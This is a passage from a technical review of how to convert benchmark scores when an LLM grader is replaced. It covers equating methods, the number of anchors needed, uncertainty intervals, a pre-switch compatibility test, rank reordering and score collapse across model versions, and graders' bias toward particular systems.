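| Mean shift | 160 points | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 points | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 points | 14% | 14% |

Even after the best correction, Nova Lite put 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

### Why the most flexible method did worse

Sunkavalli attributes the equipercentile result to overfitting, meaning the conversion fit chance features of the 100 anchor essays. Flexible methods do carry that risk, but a different explanation accounts for the figures almost exactly.

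Suppose the human marks have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlate at $\rho$ with a model's marks. Formulas in Moses imply the following typical errors for a conversion that matches the human spread and for a regression line:

$$\text{matching the spread: } \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)} \qquad\qquad \text{regression: } \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

In Sunkavalli's data, $\sigma$ is about 180 and the average correlation is about 0.515. The formulas then give errors of 177 and 154 points, close to the 178 and 154 reported for the equipercentile and linear methods. The equipercentile method therefore probably did worse because it gave the converted marks the same spread as the human marks. Sunkavalli's "linear equating" was probably a regression line, because the linear formula given earlier would also have produced an error of about 177 points.

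With a correlation near 0.5, the best guess for any single essay is close to the average, so a conversion that spreads the marks out makes larger errors. The mean shift did fairly well because it left the models' marks with their narrow standard deviation of about 137, which kept the guesses nearer the average.

The error on single essays is therefore a bad way to choose a conversion for a leaderboard, because it favours regression, which isn't symmetric and so can't equate scores. But the experiment does show that when two sets of marks are this weakly related, no conversion makes them interchangeable.

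The equipercentile formula did much better in *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026). The paper's version, streaming quantile matching, keeps running counts of grader and human scores and updates the conversion after each new human label. Across five datasets and four graders, it ranked first of 17 methods and reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale.

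Part of the ranking depended on how closely the converted scores matched the distribution of human scores, which favours a method built to match distributions. The scale probably helped as well, because it has only five values to convert, compared with 26 possible totals for a Portuguese essay, so there is more data for each one.

### How many anchors a conversion needs

When Sunkavalli used a mean shift, the typical error was 167 points with 10 human-marked anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Ten anchors would be far too few for a benchmark, even though they did almost as well as 100 here.

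After the shift, the differences between human and model marks have a standard deviation of about 160 points. With 10 anchors, the standard error of the shift is 160/√10, or about 51 points. This adds little to the error for a single essay, which rises from about 160 points to √(160² + 51²), or about 168. But the error in the shift is the same for every converted mark, so it doesn't average out. A system's average over 1,000 responses would still be wrong by about 51 points. With 100 anchors, this error falls to 16 points.

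Linking two graders directly is more precise than linking each to human marks. When Sunkavalli used 100 anchor essays to remove the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the remaining error had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Both versions presumably scored the same 100 essays, so the human marks would cancel out of the difference.

Detecting a shift takes fewer anchors than measuring it. If both versions score the same 20 essays, a paired t-test has at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts in the table. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Claude Opus versions takes about 100 essays. Tracking the model's agreement with human marks was less efficient. It had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point drop with 20 essays and a 93% chance with 50, and it didn't show the direction or size of the change.

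The anchors have to come from the benchmark itself. Sunkavalli had eleven of the models mark some Portuguese essays again, giving a single overall mark instead of using the five-part rubric. The resulting changes in the models' severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. A maintainer who borrowed a conversion from another benchmark, or kept one after rewriting the rubric, could introduce an error as large as the one the conversion was meant to remove.

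### Attaching uncertainty to a converted score

A converted score has two sources of error. The old score itself would have been slightly different with another sample of items, and the conversion would have been different with another set of anchors. If the errors are independent and $b$ is the slope of the conversion,

$$SE(y)^2 \approx b^2\,SE(x)^2 + SE_{\text{conv}}(x)^2$$

The last term is the standard error of equating, which Moses defines as the standard deviation of the converted score over repeated samples. Leaderboards that print an interval for each score often include only the first kind of error, which makes the interval too narrow for a converted score.

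For example, system A scored 64 with the old grader, and system B scored 60 with the new one. Subtracting the 12-point shift from A's score gives 52, which puts B 8 points ahead. Each score comes from 1,000 items and has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The table shows how the number of anchors affects the comparison.

| Anchor responses | Standard error of the 12-point shift | 95% interval for B's lead |
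|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 3.1 to 12.9 points |
| 50 | 5.4 points | −3.4 to 19.4 points |

With 50 anchors, the maintainer can't tell whether B is better than A. Scoring more items wouldn't help much, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the conversion. But the conversion error cancels out when the maintainer compares two old systems converted by the same shift. A leaderboard could therefore show one interval for comparing old systems with each other and a wider one for comparing old systems with new ones.

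For conversions based on error rates, resampling is an easier way to get an interval than working out a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used resampling when estimating, from an imperfect classifier's verdicts, how often different reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar comments. Each of 10,000 rounds drew a new sample of the 82 papers, drew new values for the classifier's error rates from the range consistent with its labeled test data, and recalculated the corrected estimate. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

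A benchmark maintainer could do the same with items instead of papers. Each resampling round should draw whole items, with every system's response to them, because a confusing item affects many systems at once. If both graders' error rates come from the same labeled responses, each round should also resample those responses once and use that sample for both graders, because the graders' mistakes overlap.

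### Why a few dozen systems are too few

Maintainers often have only the total scores of systems that both graders have scored. If $n$ systems have roughly normally distributed scores and the two graders' scores correlate at $\rho$, the standard error of a linear conversion is about

$$SE_{\text{conv}}(x) = SD_Y\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,\bigl(2 + (1+\rho)z^2\bigr)}{n}}$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations between $x$ and the average. The error grows with distance from the average, so it is largest for the leading systems and the weakest ones.

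With 30 systems, a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.95, the standard error is about 0.6 points for an average system and 0.9 for one at the 90th percentile. A similar calculation for the equipercentile method gives about 1.5 and 2.2 points, respectively. The equipercentile errors are more than twice as large because each part of the curve depends on the few systems near that score. Only three of the 30 systems are above the 90th percentile, and one unusual system among them can distort the conversion for all scores in that range. New systems are likely to score above all 30, where the method has no data.

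The number of independent systems is usually smaller than the total. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that 1,000 systems from a public leaderboard came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. Thirty systems on a leaderboard may likewise include several closely related ones that a grader tends to treat alike. Rasch models don't remove this problem. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang et al., 2026) examines how models of this type can distort conclusions when the set of systems is small or far from normally distributed.

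With only a few dozen systems, a mean shift or a linear conversion is a better choice than an equipercentile conversion. If the graders give numerical marks, maintainers can instead fit an equipercentile conversion to thousands of individual responses. They should convert each response's mark before averaging, because a curved conversion gives a different result when applied to a system's average. Fitting to individual responses doesn't work for right-or-wrong verdicts, which have only two values to match.

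Even a precise conversion does not change the order of the scores. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, the median rank correlation between graders and people was 0.494 both before and after conversion. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend converting scores only if the new grader has shifted the scale, and rescoring the responses if the new grader ranks them differently.

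## When the new grader reorders responses or stops separating them

Zhang and Yang model how a grader arrives at a score. The model shows which changes of grader a conversion can undo, and they use it to advise when to convert and when to rescore.

### Origin, order and resolution

In the model, a grader assesses a response $x$ on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, adds up the assessments with weights, and turns the total into a score:

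$$s(x) = g\bigl(w \cdot z(x) + b\bigr)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the assessments, $w$ gives their weights, $b$ is an offset that makes the grader lenient or severe, and $g$ is an increasing function that produces the reported score. A new grader can have a different offset (a change of origin), different relative weights (a change of order) or a flatter $g$ (a loss of resolution).

The table shows how each change affects the scores of four invented responses. The old grader averages soundness and novelty, and each of the last three columns shows the scores after one change to that grader.

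| Response | Soundness | Novelty | Old grader | Offset 1 point lower | Soundness gets three quarters of the weight | Flatter scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8.5 | 7 |
| L | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| M | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| N | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 7 |

Adding 1 point to each score undoes the change of offset. When soundness gets more weight, N overtakes L. With the flatter scale, the scores range from 6.8 to 7.2 before rounding, but the grader reports whole numbers, so every response gets a 7.

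No function of the old score can reproduce the reweighted scores. The old grader gave L and M both a 6, so any function $h$ converts them to the same score, $h(6)$, but the new grader gives them 5 and 7.

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. If the criteria's relative weights change, some trade-off between criteria leaves the old total unchanged but changes the new one. Two responses that differ by that trade-off tie under the old grader but not under the new one. L and N weren't tied, but they swapped places, so a conversion would have to map the higher old score to the lower new score, which no increasing function does.

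If every weight grows or shrinks by the same factor, the responses keep their order and old scores can be converted to new ones. The conversion recovers the weighted total from the old score, multiplies it by that factor, and applies the new grader's offset and scale.

### Three version changes on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang looked for these changes in three pairs of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The Mistral change looked harmless because, according to the model card in Red Hat AI's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, version 3.2 is "a minor update" that should match or slightly improve on 3.1 outside three named areas.

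The graders scored research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had supplied soundness scores and verified flaws. Of the 348 proposals, 48 were anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 chosen without regard to flaws. The other 300 formed the pool. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, freezing the prompts and analysis code before each stage.

In the table, changes in the average are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the new version is more lenient. The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both versions put the pool in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The pool figures for Qwen and Gemma come from 220 of the 300 proposals.

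| Version change | Change in average, anchors | Change in average, pool | Rank correlation, pool | Share of the top 30% replaced | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.31 | +0.33 | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.30 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.65 | +0.45 | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

The Qwen and Mistral shifts remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the Gemma shift didn't. Mistral's main problem is that version 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, which the average doesn't show.

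Picking proposals at random would replace 70% of the top 30%, so all three turnover figures are high. They are rough, though. The paper's appendices imply turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral. With 86% of pairs tied, Mistral's top 30% depends largely on how the analysis breaks ties. The rank correlations are safer to rely on because they are nearly the same throughout the paper.

The new grader's order may be better than the old one's. Zhang and Yang measured the gap, in standard deviations, between a grader's average scores for clean and flawed anchors. The gap rose from 1.9 to 3.2 for Qwen and from 1.0 to 3.9 for Gemma. Gemma 4's scores also correlated with the reviewers' soundness scores at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five graders. Requiring a new grader to reproduce Gemma 3's order would therefore preserve many of Gemma 3's mistakes.

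### How the Mistral scores collapsed

Mistral-Small 3.2 could still tell the proposals apart, but it failed to turn that assessment into a number. It wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when prompted only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones, which version 3.1 did not.

Changing the sampling temperature made little difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still below the 0.94 for version 3.1 under the original wording. In a separate test on 48 pieces of code, version 3.2 was much more lenient than 3.1 but separated correct code from buggy code almost as well. The collapse in spread therefore depended on the model, the prompt and the task together, so maintainers need to check a new grader on their own benchmark.

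Milder losses of resolution are common. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, found that a scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored responses from 1 to 5. It scored the preferred response above the rejected one in 50% of pairs and at least as high in 93%, so it tied about 43% of pairs.

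Ties like these can hide differences that the grader is able to detect. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5, scoring from 0 to 100, tied 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. When asked directly which of two responses was better, it almost always chose one, and its choices recovered information missing from the scores. A maintainer could switch to such comparisons, but that would change the grader again.

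### How much of the reordering is noise

Rerunning the same grader reorders some proposals, so Zhang and Yang had each of the six graders score the pool a second time. If two versions ranked the proposals identically apart from noise, the correlation between them should fall roughly between the correlations each version has with its own second run.

| Version change | Old version with itself | New version with itself | Old version with new |
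|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

All three correlations between versions are lower than that, though only slightly for Qwen. The version change raised turnover in the top 30% above the noise level by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Mistral-Small 3.1 was already a poor grader, since a second run replaced 38% of the responses in its top 30%. With version 3.2, a second run replaced only 3%, but that was because both runs broke the same ties in the same way, so the low figure is not evidence of reliability.

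### What a conversion repaired

The preregistered test converted scores with a straight line fitted to 24 anchors. To pass, the conversion had to remove at least two thirds of the average shift on other proposals, and it failed for both Qwen and Gemma 3. For Qwen it overcorrected, turning a shift of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma it turned a shift of 0.06 into one of 0.74. Gemma had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range for estimating a slope.

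When Zhang and Yang fitted the line to better anchors, 80 proposals chosen at random from the pool, it typically removed 81% of Qwen's average shift but only 25% of Gemma's.

Conversion improved scores for single proposals very little. Even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the standard deviation of the shifts by less than 8%, from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. But much of Qwen's variation was noise, which no conversion could have removed. When Zhang and Yang repeated the comparison, the correlation between each proposal's shift and its earlier value was only 0.25 for Qwen, compared with 0.81 for Gemma. Qwen's version change is therefore closer to adding the same amount to every score than the small reduction suggests, while Gemma's shifts mostly depend on the proposal.

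Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. Scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations in the third that reviewers rated lowest, and rose by 0.20 in the middle third and 0.43 in the top third. Zhang and Yang argue that no overall shift or rescaling can represent this pattern. They are right about a shift, but a line with a slope above 1 can also lower low scores and raise high ones without changing their order. The line failed here because Gemma 3's scores did not reliably identify the weak proposals.

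For Gemma, all the conversions that Zhang and Yang fitted to 40 anchors predicted the new scores less accurately than the unconverted old scores did. The typical error was 1.01 points without conversion and at least 1.20 with it. For Mistral, nearly all the new scores were the same, which made them easy to predict. An equipercentile conversion had an error of only 0.06 points there, but this doesn't show that it was the best conversion in the study.

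Zhang and Yang also tested whether the versions differed because the newer one had more subject knowledge. They gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The lists covered only about 5% of the known flaws, so the result doesn't show how graders would behave with a full reference answer.

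### A compatibility test before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader before using it for important scoring. The test takes about 200 grader calls on anchors that include known good and bad responses, with three checks made in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new grader stopped separating responses? | More than half of the scores have the same value, or the separation between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 | Withhold the new grader |
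| Has the order changed? | The rank correlation between the graders is below both graders' correlations with themselves | Rescore, or keep the old grader |
| Has only the origin moved? | The graders put more than 10% of the anchors on opposite sides of the pass mark | Convert the scores |

The average score Mistral gave the anchors rose by 0.65 standard deviations, and a maintainer who looked only at that figure might have tried to convert the scores. Checking for a collapse first prevents this mistake. Li's monitor and Sunkavalli's 20-essay check both track average scores, so neither is designed to detect a change in the order of responses.

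Either warning sign of collapse is enough reason to withhold the grader, because separation alone is unreliable. Mistral-Small 3.2 had a separation of 0.24, so close to the threshold that resampling the anchors triggered the alarm only 51% of the time. For graders that worked normally, about 24 anchors were enough, provided the anchors included both clean and flawed examples. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws couldn't be used to compare clean and flawed examples.

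They then tried the test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which they had not used to set the thresholds. On the 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 graded 0.45 standard deviations more severely than GPT-5.4 and still separated clean from flawed proposals well. The two versions placed 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the pass mark, so the test recommended a conversion.

Both versions of the grader scored 220 pool proposals, and for 33% of them only one version's score met the pass mark. A conversion fitted to the anchors reduced this to 19%. That supports the recommendation, although Zhang and Yang made this comparison after seeing their planned results. They had planned to test whether conversion improved the choice of the top 30%. It made no difference, because the conversion is an increasing function and can't change which proposals rank highest.

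The trial did not check whether the new grader reordered responses. On the anchors, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with each other, while their correlations with their own repeat scores were 0.89 and 0.92. Under the published rule, the maintainer should have rescored the responses instead of converting the scores. The same rule would reject a conversion for Qwen, whose scale had mostly just shifted its origin. The rule needs a margin for sampling error, since a gap of 0.04 on 48 anchors could easily be chance.

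### How far the results generalise

The study covers three version changes in detail. Besides the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang tried the test on two DeepSeek models. It again recommended a conversion, but they didn't check that recommendation on the pool. They wrote down the thresholds formally only after seeing some of the data. Moderate changes to the thresholds didn't alter the results, but with so few version changes, this is weak evidence that the thresholds would work elsewhere.

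Nearly all the evidence comes from research proposals. On code, Qwen's shift almost disappeared and Mistral's scores didn't collapse. In Sunkavalli's five version changes on school essays, the correlation with human marks changed by no more than 0.03. A collapse like Mistral's may therefore be rare, but there are too few cases to estimate how rare.

Replacing a grader with another company's model may reorder responses more than upgrading it would. Zhang and Yang compared twelve pairs of models from different companies on the same proposals. The median rank correlation was 0.30, and 40% to 77% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when the grader did.

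A new grader can reorder responses without reordering the systems, because some of the changes cancel out in the averages. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, predicted that rankings of systems would be stable. Five graders from three companies compared responses from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The graders' rankings had a median correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from human votes, below the 0.8 they had predicted, and the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. With only nine systems, however, random disagreement at the same rate could have produced any of these correlations.

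### Right-or-wrong verdicts

Zhang and Yang's graders all gave numerical scores. Their model extends to right-or-wrong verdicts if $g$ is a threshold, so that a response passes when its total is high enough. Apart from noise, changing the offset then flips verdicts in only one direction, while changing the weights can flip them in both. The two-by-two table of old and new verdicts shows which kind of change occurred.

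The argument that lost order can't be recovered applies even more strongly to pass/fail verdicts. All responses that passed under the old grader have the same verdict, so no function of that verdict can identify which ones the new grader would fail. This means that verdicts on single responses can't be converted even when the new grader differs only by a change of origin.

A change of origin can also reorder systems. Suppose system A gives 60 clearly right and 20 borderline responses out of 100, and system B gives 70 clearly right and none borderline. A lenient grader scores A at 80 and B at 70, while a severe one scores A at 60 and B at 70.

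Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that grader changes reordered systems on τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents in which a program checks the result of each conversation. On the banking tasks, a grader update turned some fails into passes and no passes into fails, but it reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs of systems and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. On the airline tasks, new grading criteria changed 77 of 800 verdicts, in both directions, and reversed the order of two systems.

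Studies that replaced one language model with another as a right-or-wrong grader mostly found that all scores shifted by about the same amount or hardly changed. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, a DeepSeek and a Qwen grader disagreed on 715 of 9,874 verdicts. The published counts imply that one grader was stricter in 648 of these cases and the other in 67. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did but ranked them identically. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), two versions of GPT-5.6 gave the same verdict on 749 of 750 stored answers.

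These results suggest that reordering is less of a problem when the grader only has to decide whether an answer is correct. But they involve few systems, and none of the three studies was designed to compare successive versions of a grader.

The compatibility test's thresholds don't carry over directly to right-or-wrong verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, one nearly always makes up more than half of the total, so using that as a warning sign would rule out almost every grader. A low $J$ (1 minus both error rates) is a better sign of collapse, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was only 0.14 on the FACTS test responses. Nobody has established how low $J$ can go before a maintainer should withhold a grader, or tested the 10% limit on disagreement for these verdicts.

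## Whether one conversion holds for every AI system

Maintainers estimate a conversion on the systems that exist when the grader changes, then use it to compare those systems with later ones. This works only if estimating the conversion on the later systems would have given the same result. This condition, called population invariance, is one of the six requirements for equating, and maintainers can't fully check it when they switch graders.

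### How a newer system can break a conversion

In the earlier example, the old grader scores every system 12 points higher than the new one, partly because the new grader rejects 16% of right responses. Suppose a later system explains its answers more clearly, and the new grader rejects only 10% of its right responses. The grader still accepts 4% of wrong ones. If 70% of the system's responses are right, its score is

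$$0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.04 = 0.642$$

or 64.2. Adding the 12-point shift gives 76.2. The old grader would have given this system 72, provided its own error rates stayed the same, so the converted score is 4.2 points too high. An older system that scored 75 with the old grader is right about 74% of the time, yet the leaderboard would place it below the newcomer.

Collecting more anchor responses from older systems would make the estimate of the 12-point shift more precise but wouldn't reveal the problem. The error also grows with ability, reaching 5.4 points for a system that is right 90% of the time.

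The conversion fails here because only one grader's false-reject rate changes for the new system. If a new style of writing changed both graders' rates by the same amount, the gap would still be 12 points. While the old grader is running, maintainers can check whether the conversion holds by scoring each new system with both graders. In the example, they would find a gap of 7.8 points instead of 12.

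If the old grader is no longer available, evaluators can still use gold labels to measure the new grader's error rates on the new system. They would need about 500 correct responses from the new system and 500 from older systems to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-reject rate of 10% from one of 16%. Even then, they wouldn't know how the old grader would have graded the new system's responses.

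### An index of invariance

Dorans and Holland proposed an index that compares each group's conversion with the overall one. Let $c_g(y)$ be the old-scale equivalent of a new score $y$ according to group $g$, $c(y)$ the equivalent according to all systems together, and $w_g$ the group's share of the systems. The root mean square difference is

$$\text{RMSD}(y) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,[c_g(y) - c(y)]^2}}{SD_X}$$

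where $SD_X$ is the standard deviation of the old scores. A value of 0.15 at a score of 80 means that the group conversions typically differ from the overall one by 15% of a standard deviation at that score. A companion index, REMSD, averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the root, which gives a single number.

The table applies the index to 40 invented systems that both graders have scored. The systems are grouped by release year, and each group's conversion is a mean shift.

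| Release year | Systems | Old average minus new average | Difference from the overall shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 13.0 points | +1.0 |
| 2025 | 12 | 12.0 points | 0.0 |
| 2026 | 8 | 9.5 points | −2.5 |
| All | 40 | 12.0 points | |

The weighted root mean square of the last column is √(0.5 × 1.0² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 2.5²), or 1.3 points. If the old scores have a standard deviation of 10, the index is 0.13.

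Testing organisations usually compare the index with half a reporting unit, the smallest difference that would still show after rounding. For a leaderboard that reports whole points, the threshold is 0.5 points, or 0.05 on the index, so this conversion clearly fails.

The index ignores the order of the groups, which matters here because the gap has shrunk from 13 points to 9.5 and may be smaller still for systems released in 2027. Averaging can also hide how far apart two groups are, an objection that Moses attributes to Kolen and Brennan. The shifts for 2024 and 2026 differ by 3.5 points, more than twice the 1.3-point average. Maintainers should therefore publish the shift for each group as well as the index.

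The same calculation works for model families. It needs a change for response length, because a single system writes both short and long responses. Maintainers can group the responses by length and calculate the gap within each group. If the gap is 8 points on short responses and 16 on long ones, a system whose responses are half short and half long needs a 12-point shift, and one whose responses are 90% long needs a 15.2-point shift.

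A single conversion can hold for every system even when the average gap between the two graders' scores differs between groups. If the graders differ in $J$, the gap depends on how many responses are right, so newer and stronger systems will have a different average gap. Fitting a straight line to each group and comparing the lines at the same score avoids mistaking this for a difference in conversion.

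The index can also be very noisy. *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures* (von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen, 2008) compared conversions for men and women on a licensing exam, with more than 5,000 people taking each form. The RMSD never exceeded 0.05, but at most scores its 95% interval extended above the threshold of 0.07. With samples of 500, the standard error of the REMSD was at least 0.10. Results are more precise when two graders score the same responses than when two groups of candidates take different forms, but eight systems from 2026 are still weak evidence about that year's systems in general.

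### Graders that favour particular systems

Maintainers should first check how a grader scores models from its own family. Katoch and colleagues fitted their statistical model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, including a term for favouritism toward OpenAI's models. They estimated this favouritism at 0.411 logits, enough to raise a model's chance of beating an equally able rival from 50% to 60%. Correcting for this and other biases, such as a preference for longer responses, reversed the order of about 10% of system pairs.

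The estimate of favouritism is uncertain. It has no published uncertainty interval, and it is impossible to tell from GPT-4's verdicts alone whether it favours OpenAI's models or those models are better. The paper also reports that models from the graders' own companies moved up after the correction, whereas removing favouritism should move them down.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated favouritism from quality by holding the responses fixed and changing the grader. Graders from four open-weight families compared responses from the same four families to 194 prompts, and no grader was given its own responses. The table shows how often each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

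| Family | Wins with its own family's grader | Wins with the other three graders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

With response quality held constant, the Qwen and Yi graders favoured their own families equally. Judging by these averages, replacing a Qwen grader with a Yi grader would lower Qwen's win rate by about 8 points and raise Yi's by about 8, so no single conversion could correct both. A simpler comparison that ignored quality would have been misleading, because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. In that comparison, the Qwen grader preferred Qwen's responses to other families' by 16 points, while the Yi grader showed no preference for Yi's.

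Models from the same company can differ in how much they favour their own responses. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own responses too high, while the earlier Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did so and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. Upgrading a grader to a newer model from the same company can therefore change how it scores that company's systems.

Graders can also favour systems unrelated to them. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested 48 graders on responses from 63 systems to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. They used ten language models, each asked for a verdict in four ways, and eight reward models, which are trained to output a quality score. For each pair of systems, they compared the win rate based on the grader's judgments with the win rate from human votes on Chatbot Arena. They defined a grader's bias toward a system as the average difference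 across all that system's opponents.

Most graders favoured the model Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the graders was 38th. Some graders favoured their own model, but this was not consistent. Graders whose bias varied more from system to system tended to agree less with the human ranking, with a correlation of −0.56.

Many graders also exaggerated the differences between systems. When people preferred the stronger system 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often picked it more than 90% of the time. A conversion can correct this exaggeration, which Gera and colleagues removed before calculating bias, but it can't correct the remaining bias toward particular systems.

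A conversion between two graders can still work when both are biased relative to human votes. If the old and new graders overrate Athene-70B by the same amount, the converted score will match the old one, although both will be too high. The conversion fails when the graders favour different systems.

The graders in Han and Kim's later study did favour different companies' systems. The study also compares graders with people more directly, because people voted on the same responses that the graders graded. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' systems more than voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's systems down. GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. All five graders rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did, so that bias would partly cancel in a conversion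 from one of these graders to another.

### Fine-tuned graders and newer responses

A grader trained on responses from one generation of systems may be less accurate on the next. Singh, Xu and colleagues tested this with competition mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026). They trained some graders on responses from four older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others on responses from five newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each grader had to pick the correct response from a pair, and its choice counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

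One experiment combined three base models with three training methods to make nine graders. When trained on older responses, all nine were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on newer responses instead improved accuracy on those responses by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On older responses, the retrained graders ranged from 3.3 points less accurate to 2.1 points more accurate than the graders they would replace.

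The mismatch between training and test responses seems to matter in itself. The newer responses may have been harder to grade, but if that were the whole explanation, the retrained graders should have been more accurate on the older ones, and eight of the nine were less accurate on them.

Maintainers can continue training an old grader instead of training a replacement from scratch. Singh and colleagues also tried this with one of the training methods, training the old graders further on newer responses. This narrowed the accuracy gap between older and newer responses from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

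These results don't show whether a newer system's score would be too high or too low, because both responses in each pair came from the same model. Similar accuracy on older responses doesn't guarantee similar scores either. But the drop in accuracy is evidence against a central assumption behind the 12-point shift, that a grader's error rates stay the same for new systems.

### Which disagreements average out

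Benchmark scores are averages over many items, so some disagreements between graders disappear. For system $s$ and item $i$, let $d_{si}$ be the new verdict minus the old one. It has three parts:

$$d_{si} = m + b_s + e_{si}$$

Here $m$ is the average shift for all systems, $b_s$ is the extra shift for this system, and $e_{si}$ is the remainder for the single response. The conversion removes $m$, and averaging over many items shrinks $e_{si}$, but neither affects $b_s$.

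Suppose the graders disagree on 16% of responses, the average shift is 12 points, and $b_s$ has a standard deviation of 2 points across systems. The table shows the typical error in one system's converted score, ignoring error in the estimate of $m$.

| Items in the benchmark | Error from single responses | Error from the system's own shift | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 points | 2.0 points | 4.3 points |
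| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

Expanding the benchmark from 100 items to 1,000 nearly halves the error, but a further tenfold expansion makes little difference.

A disagreement between the graders that depends only on the item is harmless if every system answers the same items. If the new grader fails every response to one ambiguous question that the old grader always passed, all systems lose the same amount, and the loss becomes part of $m$. Disagreements tied to a style of writing are a bigger problem because one system may use that style throughout the benchmark. Severity that depends on the quality of the response is also a bigger problem, as when Zhang and Yang's newer Gemma grader marked weak proposals down and strong ones up.

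Han and Kim took 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference and tested how many verdicts each grader needed to reliably pick the system humans preferred. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, fewer than human voters needed on some of them. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. On many of those pairs, its verdicts were split almost evenly or favoured the other system, so more verdicts would mostly have made the wrong answer more certain.

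### Estimating the effect for each system

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have developed a regression framework that can estimate $b_s$. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score with separate terms for the grader, the system and the combination of the two:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{grader, system}}$$

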